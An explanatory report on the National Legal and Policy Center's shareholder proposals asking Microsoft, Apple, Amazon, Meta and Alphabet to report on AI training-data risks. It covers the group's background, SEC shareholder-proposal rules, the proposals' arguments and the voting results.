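# The National Legal and Policy Center's Shareholder Proposals on AI

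## The organisation and how US shareholder proposals work

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) is a small conservative nonprofit in Falls Church, Virginia. Between 2024 and 2026 it submitted similar shareholder proposals to four of the world's largest companies, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Alphabet. A shareholder proposal is a request that one shareholder writes and the others vote on at a company's annual meeting. NLPC asked each company to publish a yearly report on how it obtains and uses the data behind its artificial intelligence, and on the resulting risks. The proposals' official titles differ, so each is called the AI data-use proposal here.

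Ken Boehm and Peter Flaherty founded NLPC in late 1991, after the Senate Ethics Committee reported on the "Keating Five", five senators who had intervened with bank regulators on behalf of a campaign donor, Charles Keating. NLPC calls that report a whitewash. It says that bigger government brings more corruption, that shrinking government is the best way to promote ethics, and that more laws or "better guidelines" will not help. Its work on shareholder proposals and technology came later.

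Boehm had been a prosecutor, a congressional aide and chairman of Citizens for Reagan, according to the Federalist Society's *Ken Boehm*. He was NLPC's chairman from 1994 until his death on April 13, 2018, according to NLPC's *Ken Boehm, 1949-2018*. Flaherty, who was president for much of that time, is now chairman and chief executive.

The two men became known for ethics complaints. Boehm searched public records and found that an Air Force official, Darleen Druyun, had sold her home to a Boeing lawyer while the two were negotiating a multibillion-dollar contract for tanker aircraft. NLPC complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2003. Boeing's chief executive resigned, and Druyun and Boeing's chief financial officer went to prison. In 2008 Flaherty went uninvited on a Caribbean trip led by Representative Charles Rangel, a Democrat, and photographed and recorded evidence of corporate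 sponsorship. According to NLPC's *Peter Flaherty*, that evidence contributed to the House's censure of Rangel in 2010. Representative Alan Mollohan, also a Democrat, left the House Ethics Committee after NLPC questioned his finances, but the Justice Department brought no charges. NLPC has also regularly targeted labour unions, and InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups, lists a separate NLPC project on them.

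NLPC has very little money for an organisation that takes on companies of this size. Tax data in ProPublica's *National Legal & Policy Center* show 2024 revenue of $2.74 million, 93% of it from contributions, and spending of $2.56 million. Flaherty earned about $325,000 that year. The figures do not break contributions down by donor. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and institutions, lists the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a large conservative funder, as an NLPC donor, but this is only a lead and does not establish how much the foundation gave or when.

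### The Corporate Integrity Project

NLPC describes the programme behind its shareholder campaigns in *Corporate Integrity Project*. The programme's leading principle is that a corporation's social responsibility is to defend and advance its shareholders' interests. "True responsibility is fidelity to one's own mission", NLPC writes, as opposed to anyone else's political agenda. The project also aims to expose companies that seek influence over public officials, and to fight corporate donations to groups that it considers hostile to a free economy. On these principles, NLPC has to defend a proposal about AI as a way of protecting shareholders' investment, even where the harm falls mainly on the public.

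Paul Chesser, who directs the project, previously worked for the Heartland Institute and the John Locke Foundation, two free-market think tanks. NLPC credits his associate director, Luke Perlot, with leading its work on AI ethics and consumer privacy at Apple and Microsoft. Before the AI proposals, Flaherty had spoken at the annual meetings of Alphabet and Facebook and had warned for years that big Silicon Valley firms threatened privacy and civil liberties.

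In Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Shareholders Ramp Up as ESG Proposals Dip*, Perlot explained why conservatives file proposals. He argued that most proposals used to come from the left, so companies heard only one side, and that conservative filings "give companies an off-ramp". Timothy Smith of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a group on the other side of these disputes, saw a politically coordinated effort: "Clearly there's some money behind this". NLPC's accounts offer little support for that claim, since its revenue stayed between $2.4 million and $2.8 million every year from 2020 to 2024, though the claim may be true of conservative filers as a whole.

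AI is a small part of the project's work. The table sorts campaigns that NLPC publicised in the spring of 2026. It is not a complete list, but it illustrates AI's small share.

| Subject of the proposal | Companies |
|---|---|
| Independent board chair | Bank of America, Dominion Energy, Exxon Mobil, PepsiCo, Verizon, Wells Fargo |
| Cumulative voting | Netflix, Salesforce, Walmart |
| Plastic packaging | Coca-Cola, Mondelez |
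| Diversity criteria for directors | Colgate-Palmolive |
| AI data use | Alphabet, Meta |

In an independent-chair proposal, a shareholder asks a company to stop letting its chief executive also chair the board. Cumulative voting lets shareholders cast all their votes for directors for one candidate, which gives a minority a better chance of electing a director. In the plastics proposals, NLPC asks companies to revisit packaging policies that it thinks are based more on environmentalism than on science. In its Colgate-Palmolive proposal, it asked the board to drop diversity criteria when choosing nominees.

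Outside counts confirm the tilt towards board structure, although they differ on the numbers. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, counts 20 governance filings by NLPC in the first half of the year. The voting adviser Glass Lewis, in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), counts 28, most of them about the chair and the rest about cumulative voting. These filings also win more support than typical conservative proposals. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) attributes most of that year's rise in support for conservative filers to NLPC's chair proposals.

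AI was a minor subject for other filers too. In *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn counted 640 shareholder proposals, of which 11 concerned AI. Only two of those 11 were about the unethical use of outside data, which is NLPC's subject.

### How a proposal reaches a vote

Shareholders own a public company, but its directors run it, and few shareholders attend the annual meeting in person. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. Before the meeting, the company sends them a proxy statement, which lists every item up for a vote along with the board's advice. Because most shareholders vote on the items listed there before the meeting, a proposal left out of the proxy statement has almost no chance of passing.

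The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took up this problem in 1942. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) recounts that the SEC concluded a company would mislead its shareholders if it left out a proposal that management knew was coming. The rule it adopted then developed into today's Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to print a shareholder's proposal in its own proxy statement if the proposal meets certain conditions. NLPC wants less government, but it relies on this federal regulation to get a hearing from the world's largest companies.

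The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, sets the conditions for filing. The filer must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares continuously for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. The filer must also promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer to talk to the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. These terms date from 2020. Before that, $2,000 held for one year was enough. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) also explains that shareholders may no longer pool their holdings to qualify. The sums are still tiny compared with the value of the companies, so an organisation with a budget under $3 million can file proposals at dozens of them.

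A person may file only one proposal per company per meeting, whether directly or through someone else. If NLPC files a proposal asking Meta about AI data, for example, it cannot also file one there for an independent chair for the same meeting.

A proposal, including its supporting statement, may not exceed 500 words. The resolved clause is the sentence that states what shareholders are to approve, and the supporting statement argues for it. The clause is nearly always worded as a request. State law gives the management of a company to its board, and the SEC has long held that shareholders generally cannot give directors orders by resolution, so a proposal worded as a command risks exclusion.

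After receiving a proposal, the company can try to settle with the filer, who may withdraw it in return for a change of policy or more disclosure. Shareholder groups achieve some of their aims this way, without a vote. In February 2026, Goldman Sachs announced that it would stop considering race and sexual orientation when recruiting directors, after a private request from NLPC, which owns a small stake in the bank.

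The company can also try to keep the proposal off the ballot. Rule 14a-8 lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion. Rinkerman writes in *AI Proxy Wars* that companies objecting to an AI proposal typically argue that it deals with "ordinary business", meaning day-to-day matters that belong to management. Filers usually answer that the proposal raises a policy issue too significant to count as routine.

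For decades SEC staff informally refereed these disputes. A company would ask for a "no-action" letter, an assurance that staff would not recommend enforcement if it left the proposal out. In November 2025 the staff largely gave up that role. During the 2026 season they raised no objection whenever a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, and in August 2026 they stopped responding.

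Companies tried to exclude fewer proposals despite the changes. Gibson Dunn counted 179 requests to do so in 2026, down from 378 in 2025, and Glass Lewis concluded that companies were reluctant to act without the SEC's backing. Perlot had told the Financial Times, in remarks that NLPC republished, that "well crafted proposals will still get through". Getting proposals onto ballots may become harder, since the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the rule.

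If the proposal survives, the company prints it in its proxy statement, and the board may add its reasons for opposing it. The rule sets no word limit on the board's reply, but it requires the company to send the reply to the filer at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement with the SEC, so that the filer can challenge anything materially false.

A filer who wants more than 500 words can write directly to other investors through an exempt solicitation, a memorandum that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to cast their votes. Anyone who sends one while owning more than $5 million of the company's shares must file a notice with the SEC, which publishes it. Smaller holders, including NLPC, used to file voluntarily because the SEC's database gave them free publicity and an official-looking platform. In 2025 NLPC filed 25 of these notices, tying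 with As You Sow, a progressive group, for the most of any filer.

In January 2026 SEC staff announced that they would object to voluntary notices, most of which they regarded as a means "to generate publicity". NLPC's total assets were $2.6 million at the end of 2024, so it could hardly have held the $5 million of a company's stock that makes a notice mandatory. Gibson Dunn found that filings by all shareholders dropped from 211 to 64, counting up to June 1 of each year, and NLPC disappeared from the list of frequent filers. NLPC had lost a distribution channel but could still make its argument, and it kept writing the memoranda. In the spring of 2026 it announced that it had circulated one to Alphabet's investors, and it sent another to Meta's.

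The filer or a qualified representative must appear at the meeting and present the proposal. Companies' own meeting procedures, not Rule 14a-8, often limit the speech to three minutes. If neither appears and the filer has no good cause, the company may exclude all of that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

Most shareholders vote by proxy ahead of the meeting, before anyone has spoken. The result is advisory, so even a majority would not oblige the board to publish the report NLPC wants. Directors who ignore a majority may, however, face opposition at their next election. A majority is unrealistic for most proposals on social questions, so filers judge their results by lower levels of support.

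### Filing the same question again

Under Rule 14a-8, a company may refuse to print a proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject in the preceding five calendar years and support at the latest vote was below the resubmission threshold. That threshold is 5% of votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. The thresholds were 3%, 6% and 10% until the SEC raised them in 2020.

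A proposal that wins 12% of the vote every year meets the threshold after its first vote but fails after its second, because the threshold rises. Only the most recent result is compared with the threshold. Changing the title does not reset the count, because the test concerns the subject matter, and nothing in the text limits it to proposals from the same filer. A company can exclude a proposal on this ground only if the latest vote took place within the preceding three calendar years, and it may choose to print the proposal anyway.

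The thresholds are hardest to meet at companies with dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, ten per share at Meta and Alphabet. A founder who owns a tenth of the voting shares, each with ten votes against everyone else's one, controls slightly more than half of the vote. Because the thresholds count all votes cast, a founder's opposition can keep a proposal below them even when most other investors support it.

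## What NLPC's AI filings ask for and argue

NLPC first put the AI data-use proposal to a vote at Microsoft in late 2024. During 2025 it took the proposal to Apple, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet and then back to Microsoft, and in 2026 it filed again at Meta and Alphabet. Because NLPC could file only one proposal per meeting, other subjects replaced AI at Amazon and Microsoft in 2026. The Amazon proposal, which NLPC supported with the memorandum *Amazon’s Climate Pledge* (2026), concerned the cost of the company's climate commitments. The Microsoft proposal concerned shareholders' right to file proposals at all, and the two sides settled, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

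### The request and its versions

The full text of NLPC's 2024 proposal to Microsoft, *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, is in the resolutions database of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. In the resolved clause, NLPC asks for a report within a year of the annual meeting, with yearly updates. Microsoft would assess the risks to its operations and finances, and to public welfare, from "the real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training its AI. It would also describe what it does about those risks and how it measures whether those efforts work. It could leave out proprietary or legally privileged information, and the report's cost would have to be reasonable.

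Measurement is probably the hardest part for a company to satisfy. A company can describe its policies in a few pages, but to show that they work, it needs tests or figures that it is willing to publish every year. In its 2025 proposal to Microsoft, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight*, NLPC complains that the company has no public metrics for its work on data ethics, though NLPC does not suggest any itself.

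It also leaves "unethical", "improper" and "external" undefined. The last omission matters most, because "external" data naturally means data from outside the company, such as web pages and books, while much of NLPC's evidence concerns information that companies collect from their own users. A board that read the word that way could answer the request in full and omit most of what worries NLPC.

For Meta in 2025 and Alphabet in both years, NLPC widened the clause to cover the "deployment" of AI as well as its development and training. The longer wording, which appears in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, also covers what happens to people's data once a product is in use. In *The case to vote FOR Proposal Number 11*, its 2025 memorandum to Alphabet's investors, NLPC worries that Google's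 Gemini models could take in private emails or business documents through features in Gmail and Workspace, then show them to the wrong people.

NLPC worded the Apple clause as an accusation. It dropped the words "real or potential", so that in PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc* the risks come from "Apple's unethical or improper usage of external data". A shareholder who wanted more disclosure but had seen no proof of misconduct had to endorse that wording or vote no. The supporting statement contains no such proof. In it, NLPC acknowledges that Apple has promised not to train its models on private information, and bases its case on Apple's partnership with OpenAI and reported talks with Meta.

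### The evidence against each company

Most of NLPC's evidence is about privacy in general. Less of it concerns how companies obtained the data that trained their AI.

| Company | Main evidence in NLPC's filings | Link to AI training data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Lawsuits accusing its partner OpenAI of scraping personal data, and both firms of infringing copyright | Direct, but alleged |
| Microsoft | Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what users do | None shown |
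| Apple | The same allegations against OpenAI | Through a partner |
| Amazon | Weak internal control of customer data; Alexa data shared with up to 41 advertising partners; a reported leak by its Q chatbot | None shown |
| Meta | A privacy policy that permits AI development with personal data without explicit consent | Direct |
| Meta | A €1.2 billion EU privacy fine | None shown |
| Alphabet | A settlement over tracking people who browsed in private mode | None shown |
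| Alphabet | An Irish regulator's inquiry into one of its AI models | Direct, at the inquiry stage |

In its filings on both Microsoft and Apple, NLPC quotes the claim that OpenAI took "essentially every piece of data exchanged on the internet it could take". The words come from the plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit, and NLPC adds "allegedly". The New York Times's copyright suit is more direct evidence against Microsoft, because the newspaper sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. NLPC's complaint about Recall differs in that it does not claim Microsoft trains models on the feature's screenshots. Microsoft delayed Recall after public resistance and then released it.

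The Amazon filing, NLPC's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025), fits the request least well. NLPC argues that Amazon employees shared and misused customer data so widely that the company's security staff could not map it all. That is a good reason to doubt that Amazon would handle data for AI properly, but it is not an example of Amazon training AI on improperly obtained external data.

NLPC's evidence on Meta is stronger on the policy change than on the fine. Luke Perlot, who presented the proposal at Meta's 2025 meeting, said European regulators had imposed the fine for unlawful data transfers, according to NLPC's transcript (2025). He also described the Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp material behind Meta's Llama models as memories that people share with friends, but the figure NLPC quoted in its written proposal was for images and videos shared publicly.

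NLPC updated its arguments when it refiled its proposals. For Microsoft's 2025 meeting, it added the release of Recall and a class action by LinkedIn Premium users, who alleged that the Microsoft-owned site had disclosed their private messages to train AI. In 2026 it turned to Google's privacy settlements. According to the summary in AI Today's *Google Just Paid $1.9 Billion in Privacy Settlements; Shareholders Should Intervene*, these came to nearly $1.9 billion over the past year and raised concerns about how Google governs AI. A $1.375 billion settlement with Texas probably accounts for most of that total. NLPC had already cited that settlement in its 2025 memorandum, but it described the case as one about privacy violations and did not link it to AI.

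### From a shortage of data to shareholder value

NLPC begins by arguing that developers need more and more high-quality data and that the public internet may not hold enough, so some developers will turn to unethical or illegal sources. That conclusion does not follow, because a developer that runs short can also buy or generate data, and Microsoft told shareholders in 2025 that it does both. NLPC's case would be little weaker without the scarcity claim, though. The lawsuits it cites are largely about scraping what is already on the web, so improper use may be a problem whether or not the data runs out.

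NLPC also cites the risk of lawsuits and fines. *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024), the first of its two memoranda to Microsoft's investors, puts the possible cost of the New York Times case in the billions and notes that EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so its maximum fine would be about $11.3 billion, or roughly 11% of that year's profit. Investors would notice a fine that large, but it would not threaten the company, and Meta's record fine was far smaller.

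Meta's recent losses in court support the general point that privacy failures can be expensive. In August 2025 a federal jury found that the company had secretly recorded menstrual data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025). A year later, Dinzeo and Swift (2026) reported in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* that damages could reach that amount. Two more jury defeats in March 2026 are weaker support because one was about the grooming and harm of minors on Meta's platforms and the other was about addictive products, according to As You Sow's *Jury Verdicts Against Meta Validate Longstanding Investor Concerns on Child Safety* (2026). None of the three verdicts was about training AI.

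NLPC emphasises the rewards of good behaviour more than the penalties for bad behaviour. It argues that consumers distrust companies with their data, so a developer known for privacy would win customers. It cites a forecast that generative AI will be a $1.3 trillion market by 2032, in which small changes in market share would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The arithmetic is fair, since one percentage point would be $13 billion, but NLPC doesn't estimate how much share a reputation for privacy would win.

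It bases that link on an article the consulting firm McKinsey published in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, which reports what consumers said about their attitudes. McKinsey wrote that privacy "can create a business advantage" and that customers "may" leave companies they distrust. Perlot later made a stronger claim at Meta, presenting it as a finding that privacy leaders gain a durable advantage "while laggards bleed users and revenue". The passage that NLPC reprints also says that many consumers set their privacy concerns aside when a product is critically important to them. If AI becomes as indispensable as NLPC expects, that exception could cover much of the market.

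Google is a further difficulty for NLPC's argument, because fifteen years of privacy scandals evidently did not drive most of its users away. In the Alphabet memorandum, NLPC lists scandals going back to 2010, when Google's Street View cars captured fragments of emails and passwords from home Wi-Fi networks. It also describes Google as dominant in search, with the business supplying nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue.

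NLPC also gives competitors the same commercial advice. It urged both Amazon (NLPC, 2025) and Alphabet (NLPC, 2025) to use privacy to set themselves apart from Microsoft and Meta, and it gave Microsoft and Meta much the same advice. The first company to take the advice might gain an edge, but the edge would disappear if they all took it. An investor who owns all of them, as anyone with a broad index fund does, would then benefit mainly from fewer fines and lawsuits.

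The last step in NLPC's argument is that a public report would serve shareholders. Some professional investors agreed. Anima, an asset manager, said it supported the 2024 Microsoft proposal because more disclosure would help investors understand how the company manages the risk. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objected in *Alphabet’s AI critics are asking the wrong questions* that NLPC and two other filers would let Alphabet "keep grading its own homework", and called for independent technical auditors. The resolved clause supports this objection. Perlot called the report "a concise audit" at Meta's and Alphabet's meetings, but NLPC does not ask for an auditor, and the exemption for proprietary and privileged information would let a company withhold its lawyers' view of its exposure.

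Olson also suggested that NLPC lobby for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would be a strange cause for an organisation that wants smaller government. Yet in these memoranda NLPC is more favourable to regulation than one would expect from its principles. It calls the European Union "a global leader in the push for stronger data rights" and presents the threat of EU fines as a useful incentive.

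### Surveillance and speech

The resolved clause contains nothing about political bias, censorship or the state. NLPC raises censorship and the state in its memoranda, which are not subject to the 500-word limit.

NLPC's argument in the 2024 Microsoft memorandum begins with Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) who had joined OpenAI's board. NLPC says that Nakasone sought to renew surveillance powers that others have since abused to spy on political opponents. As evidence of the abuse, it cites a 2020 news story about a former FBI lawyer who admitted making a false statement during the Russia investigation. The story predates the 2023 renewal campaign and does not show misconduct by Nakasone.

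NLPC also argues that Microsoft wins 25 to 30% of its federal software contracts without competitive bidding, and that officials might use those contracts to extract concessions. As precedent, it cites the "Twitter files", internal documents that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter. NLPC says they revealed that the FBI and CIA flagged posts as misinformation and recommended removing them. It warns that intelligence agencies may be "attempting a similar play with the major AI developers", whose products could come to shape public debate more than social media does.

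NLPC's argument that government agencies could use contracts to pressure AI developers is mostly conjecture. The reports it cites show that intelligence agencies and the military buy AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI, but NLPC gives no instance of an agency telling a developer what its models may say. It writes only that pressure through contracts is "entirely possible".

NLPC has more evidence to cite at Alphabet. The 2025 memorandum cites a House Judiciary Committee report on channels through which federal and election officials could flag search results and YouTube videos for removal. It also cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over White House pressure on social media companies. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Both examples concern older products, and NLPC worries that the same habits will carry over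 to AI models that can rewrite, rank or quietly demote information.

Some of these arguments resemble left-wing criticism of Silicon Valley. NLPC cites *The American Prospect* and *The Intercept* to support its claims about Microsoft's contracts, and its 2026 claim about Google's intelligence ties relies partly on MR Online, a socialist site. It also objects that secret algorithms could produce unfair results in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. NLPC repeated its warnings about the state almost word for word in late 2025, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, but it reused so much other text that it may have done this to save effort as much as from conviction.

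NLPC's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025), the later Microsoft memorandum, ends by endorsing two other filers' proposals about censorship. NLPC made its own complaint about political bias in AI in a proposal from an earlier year, which asked Alphabet's directors to disclose their political and charitable donations. NLPC cited "woke bias" in Gemini as a sign that the board had failed to keep the company neutral.

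The AI risks NLPC raises in these filings are misuse of data, surveillance, control of speech and unfair automated decisions. It does not discuss AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. In 2025 it noted that a new Microsoft team hoped to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but concluded only that Microsoft must answer for its own data. NLPC mentions safety research in its profile of Anthropic, a rival developer, as a possible commercial advantage.

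NLPC also does not want AI development to slow down. It aligns its request with the "techno-optimism" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who, in NLPC's account, wants technology to decentralise power and empower users. NLPC presents privacy as a way for Microsoft to beat its competitors.

### Holding directors to account

NLPC has also opposed the re-election of a Microsoft director, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In December 2025 it announced that it had done so for the third year in a row (NLPC, 2025), so the campaign began in 2023, a year before the AI proposal reached a vote. NLPC publicised the campaign and the proposal together but argued them separately. Neither Microsoft memorandum mentions Hoffman, and neither does Perlot's 2025 speech, although the later memorandum and the speech both cite the lawsuit against LinkedIn.

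NLPC did not use its campaign for independent chairs to raise AI issues either. None of the six companies where it publicised such proposals in the spring of 2026 is a leading AI developer, and at Meta and Alphabet NLPC had already used its one place on the ballot for the AI proposal. The Alphabet donations proposal, which complained about Gemini, is the closest NLPC came to turning an AI controversy into a question about who sits on the board.

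### The boards' replies

The boards of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all opposed the proposal. Microsoft's board answered in detail in the company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), calling the requested report unnecessary and "largely covered" by the EU's AI Act. Article 53 of that law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California was about to require something similar.

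The board also said that Microsoft trains on public web data, material licensed from publishers, data from some of its consumer services, synthetic data and human feedback. It said that Microsoft does not train on paywalled pages, sites that have opted out or sites that the US government lists as notorious for piracy. Consumers can keep their conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, out of training, and the company removes identifying details from the rest.

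That answers a good part of the request. NLPC calls the 2025 memorandum its response to the board, but the memorandum has nothing on Article 53 or the exclusions, and many of its pages repeat the 2024 version. Perlot told the meeting only that Microsoft had made "minimal changes" to its reporting. NLPC would have done better to point out that a summary of training content is not an assessment of financial and public risk, and that the board offered no measure of whether its safeguards work.

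Alphabet's board similarly said that the company already publishes regular AI responsibility reports with "detailed insights into our policies, practices, and processes". NLPC answered that Alphabet's lack of transparency weakens accountability, but did not say what those reports leave out.

NLPC and Microsoft argued most sharply over OpenAI. Microsoft's board objected that NLPC had tied the company's practices to those of OpenAI, a separate organisation that manages its own data and has published an account of how it does so. In its 2025 memorandum, NLPC accused Microsoft of having tried to "hide behind OpenAI" the year before. It said Microsoft "cannot make the same argument again this year" because it was now building its own models. The board had already repeated the argument a few weeks earlier, in its October proxy statement.

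The board has a point about responsibility, since NLPC's scraping allegations are against OpenAI. But that point is a weaker answer to the resolved clause, in which NLPC asked about risks from the data behind Microsoft's "artificial intelligence offerings". Microsoft sells products that run on OpenAI's models. If a court found that OpenAI had built those models unlawfully, Microsoft's shareholders could bear some of the cost even if Microsoft had scraped nothing itself.

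## How shareholders voted

Shareholders have rejected the AI data-use proposal in all eight votes. It came closest to passing in the first, at Microsoft in December 2024, when it received 36% of the vote. In the seven votes since, it has received between about 10% and 13%.

Microsoft (2025) published the count from its second vote, and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) includes the 2026 results for Meta and Alphabet. The other figures come from PRI's database.

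| Meeting | Votes in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | 36.19% | PRI |
| Apple, 2025 | 11.57% | PRI |
| Amazon, 2025 | 10.79% | PRI |
| Meta, 2025 | 9.93% | PRI |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 12.37% | PRI |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 13.36% | Microsoft |
| Meta, 2026 | 10.2% | Glass Lewis |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% | Glass Lewis |

Other published figures for the same votes can differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, usually because some counts include abstentions. At Alphabet in 2026, shareholders cast about 1,511 million votes for the proposal and 10,807 million against, and about 52 million abstained. Support was 12.27% without the abstentions, which rounds to Glass Lewis's figure. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the totals that Alphabet filed with the SEC, includes abstentions and gives 12.21%. Microsoft excludes abstentions, and counting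 them would lower its 2025 figure to 13.19%.

### Support without the founders' votes

Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so the official results are a poor measure of what ordinary investors thought. The outside vote is an estimate of the result without the founders' shares that carry extra votes.

Insiders hold nearly all of Alphabet's extra-vote shares, called Class B, which had 8,358 million votes in 2026. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that the holders cast all of these votes against the proposal. Subtracting them from the total of 12,370 million, abstentions included, leaves 4,012 million outside votes. The 1,511 million votes in favour are about 37.6% of those.

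This method gives the highest possible estimate of outside support for a shareholder proposal, although the analysis calls it conservative. Directors and executive officers hold about 92% of the Class B shares, and how the holders of the other 8% voted is unknown. If none of them voted, outside investors cast more of the recorded votes, and outside support was only about 32%. If they all voted for the proposal, outside support was about 21%. Both cases are extreme, but they show that the 37.6% estimate is less precise than it looks.

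The estimate for Meta is rougher. Its founder controlled 60.8% of the voting power, according to Glass Lewis. If all those votes went against the proposal, which received 10.2% support overall, then at least 26% of the outside vote was in favour. The share would be higher if many outside investors did not vote.

These estimates are far above the 11% to 13% that the proposal won in 2025 at Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, where every share has one vote. NLPC had better evidence against Meta and Alphabet than against Apple or Amazon, which may have increased support. Frustration with the founders' control may also have contributed, since an estimated 96% of Alphabet's outside vote in 2026 went to a proposal for equal voting rights. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

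In July 2026 Glass Lewis reported that, once it took unequal voting rights into account, NLPC's proposal had the highest support of any AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. On the official counts, an Amazon proposal about the effect of data centres and AI on the company's emissions targets had the most support, at 18.4%.

However, NLPC came first in a year when support for AI proposals was low. Average official support for them at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Open MIC, which campaigns for its own AI proposals, reported that earlier proposals on AI risks had won 45.7% of the independent vote at Alphabet and 53.6% at Meta. NLPC's support at those two companies barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so it came first mainly because support for its rivals' proposals fell.

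### The fall at Microsoft

Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, so its results need no such adjustment. Support fell by nearly two thirds in a year, from 36.19% to 13.36%. Based on the number of votes cast in 2025, that drop equals almost 1.2 billion votes.

Turnout does not explain the difference between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and NLPC did not change its request. Shareholders voted 6.42 billion shares in person or by proxy in 2024, according to Microsoft's *Item 5.07. Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2024), and about 6.32 billion in 2025. The resolved clause of the 2025 proposal, as recorded in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, matches the 2024 clause word for word.

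Many funds pay voting advisers to recommend how to vote, so a change in that advice could move many shares at once. One adviser, Glass Lewis, recommended voting for NLPC's proposal because more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Microsoft manages AI risks (*Proxy Paper Microsoft Corporation*, 2024). NLPC (2024) publicised the endorsement.

But Glass Lewis's support cannot by itself have produced a 36% vote. Five months later, the firm backed the same request at Amazon for the same stated reason in Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), but NLPC's proposal won only 10.79% of the vote. On the same ballot, a proposal about climate commitments and AI data centres won 20.1% even though Glass Lewis opposed it.

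Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other big adviser, may have supported the Microsoft proposal in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. That would fit the voting results well, but it is a guess, because ISS's advice for both years is unknown, as is Glass Lewis's for 2025.

A few very large shareholders could also have caused the fall. Vanguard and BlackRock together owned 16.5% of Microsoft in late 2024. Holders of about 30% of shares did not vote for or against the proposal in 2025, so a 16.5% stake would have made up roughly 24% of the votes cast. If both firms had switched from yes to no, they could have caused the whole drop, but there is no evidence that either had supported NLPC.

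Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned 1.31% of Microsoft, enough to move the result by about two points but too little to explain much of it. How the fund voted on NLPC's proposal is not known. In 2025 it backed another proposal, on human rights due diligence, according to the Anti-Defamation League, which opposed that proposal (ADL, 2025).

The British wealth manager Brewin Dolphin cast more than 99.9% of its votes against NLPC's proposal at Microsoft in 2025, and more than 99.9% for each of the two human rights proposals on the same ballot. It was willing to ask Microsoft for more disclosure, but not for the disclosure NLPC wanted. Without its 2024 vote, these figures can't show whether it changed its mind.

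Better reporting by Microsoft is another possible cause, but the timing doesn't fit well. According to Open MIC, the company published its first Responsible AI report after an earlier AI proposal won 21% of the vote. The report came out before NLPC's proposal won 36%, so investors who thought the report was enough could already have voted no then.

Some investors may have accepted the board's argument in 2025 that the EU's AI Act made the report unnecessary. But the Act also covers Alphabet and Meta, where support for NLPC's proposal hardly changed between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

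Investors were also becoming less willing to support such proposals in general. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, summarising research by ISS, reports that average support for AI proposals had declined along with support for environmental and social proposals, although most AI proposals had lost less support. This general decline is too small to explain a fall of nearly two thirds.

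The result at Apple suggests that the first Microsoft vote was unusual. Apple's shareholders voted less than three months later and gave NLPC 11.57%, and no company has come near Microsoft's 36% since. Apple's clause was worded more harshly, but Amazon's had the same wording as Microsoft's and received slightly less support than Apple's. The high Microsoft vote in 2024 may therefore need more explanation than the lower one in 2025. A large group of investors supported NLPC at Microsoft in 2024 but not elsewhere, and the available evidence does not show why.

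### Who supported it

Few investors explained their votes in public. PRI lets investors announce how they intend to vote, and five European investors announced support for the 2024 Microsoft proposal: Anima, EdenTree, Kutxabank Gestion, Thematics and VidaCaixa. PRI lists Anima and Thematics as supporters of the 2025 Alphabet proposal, and only Anima announced support at Meta.

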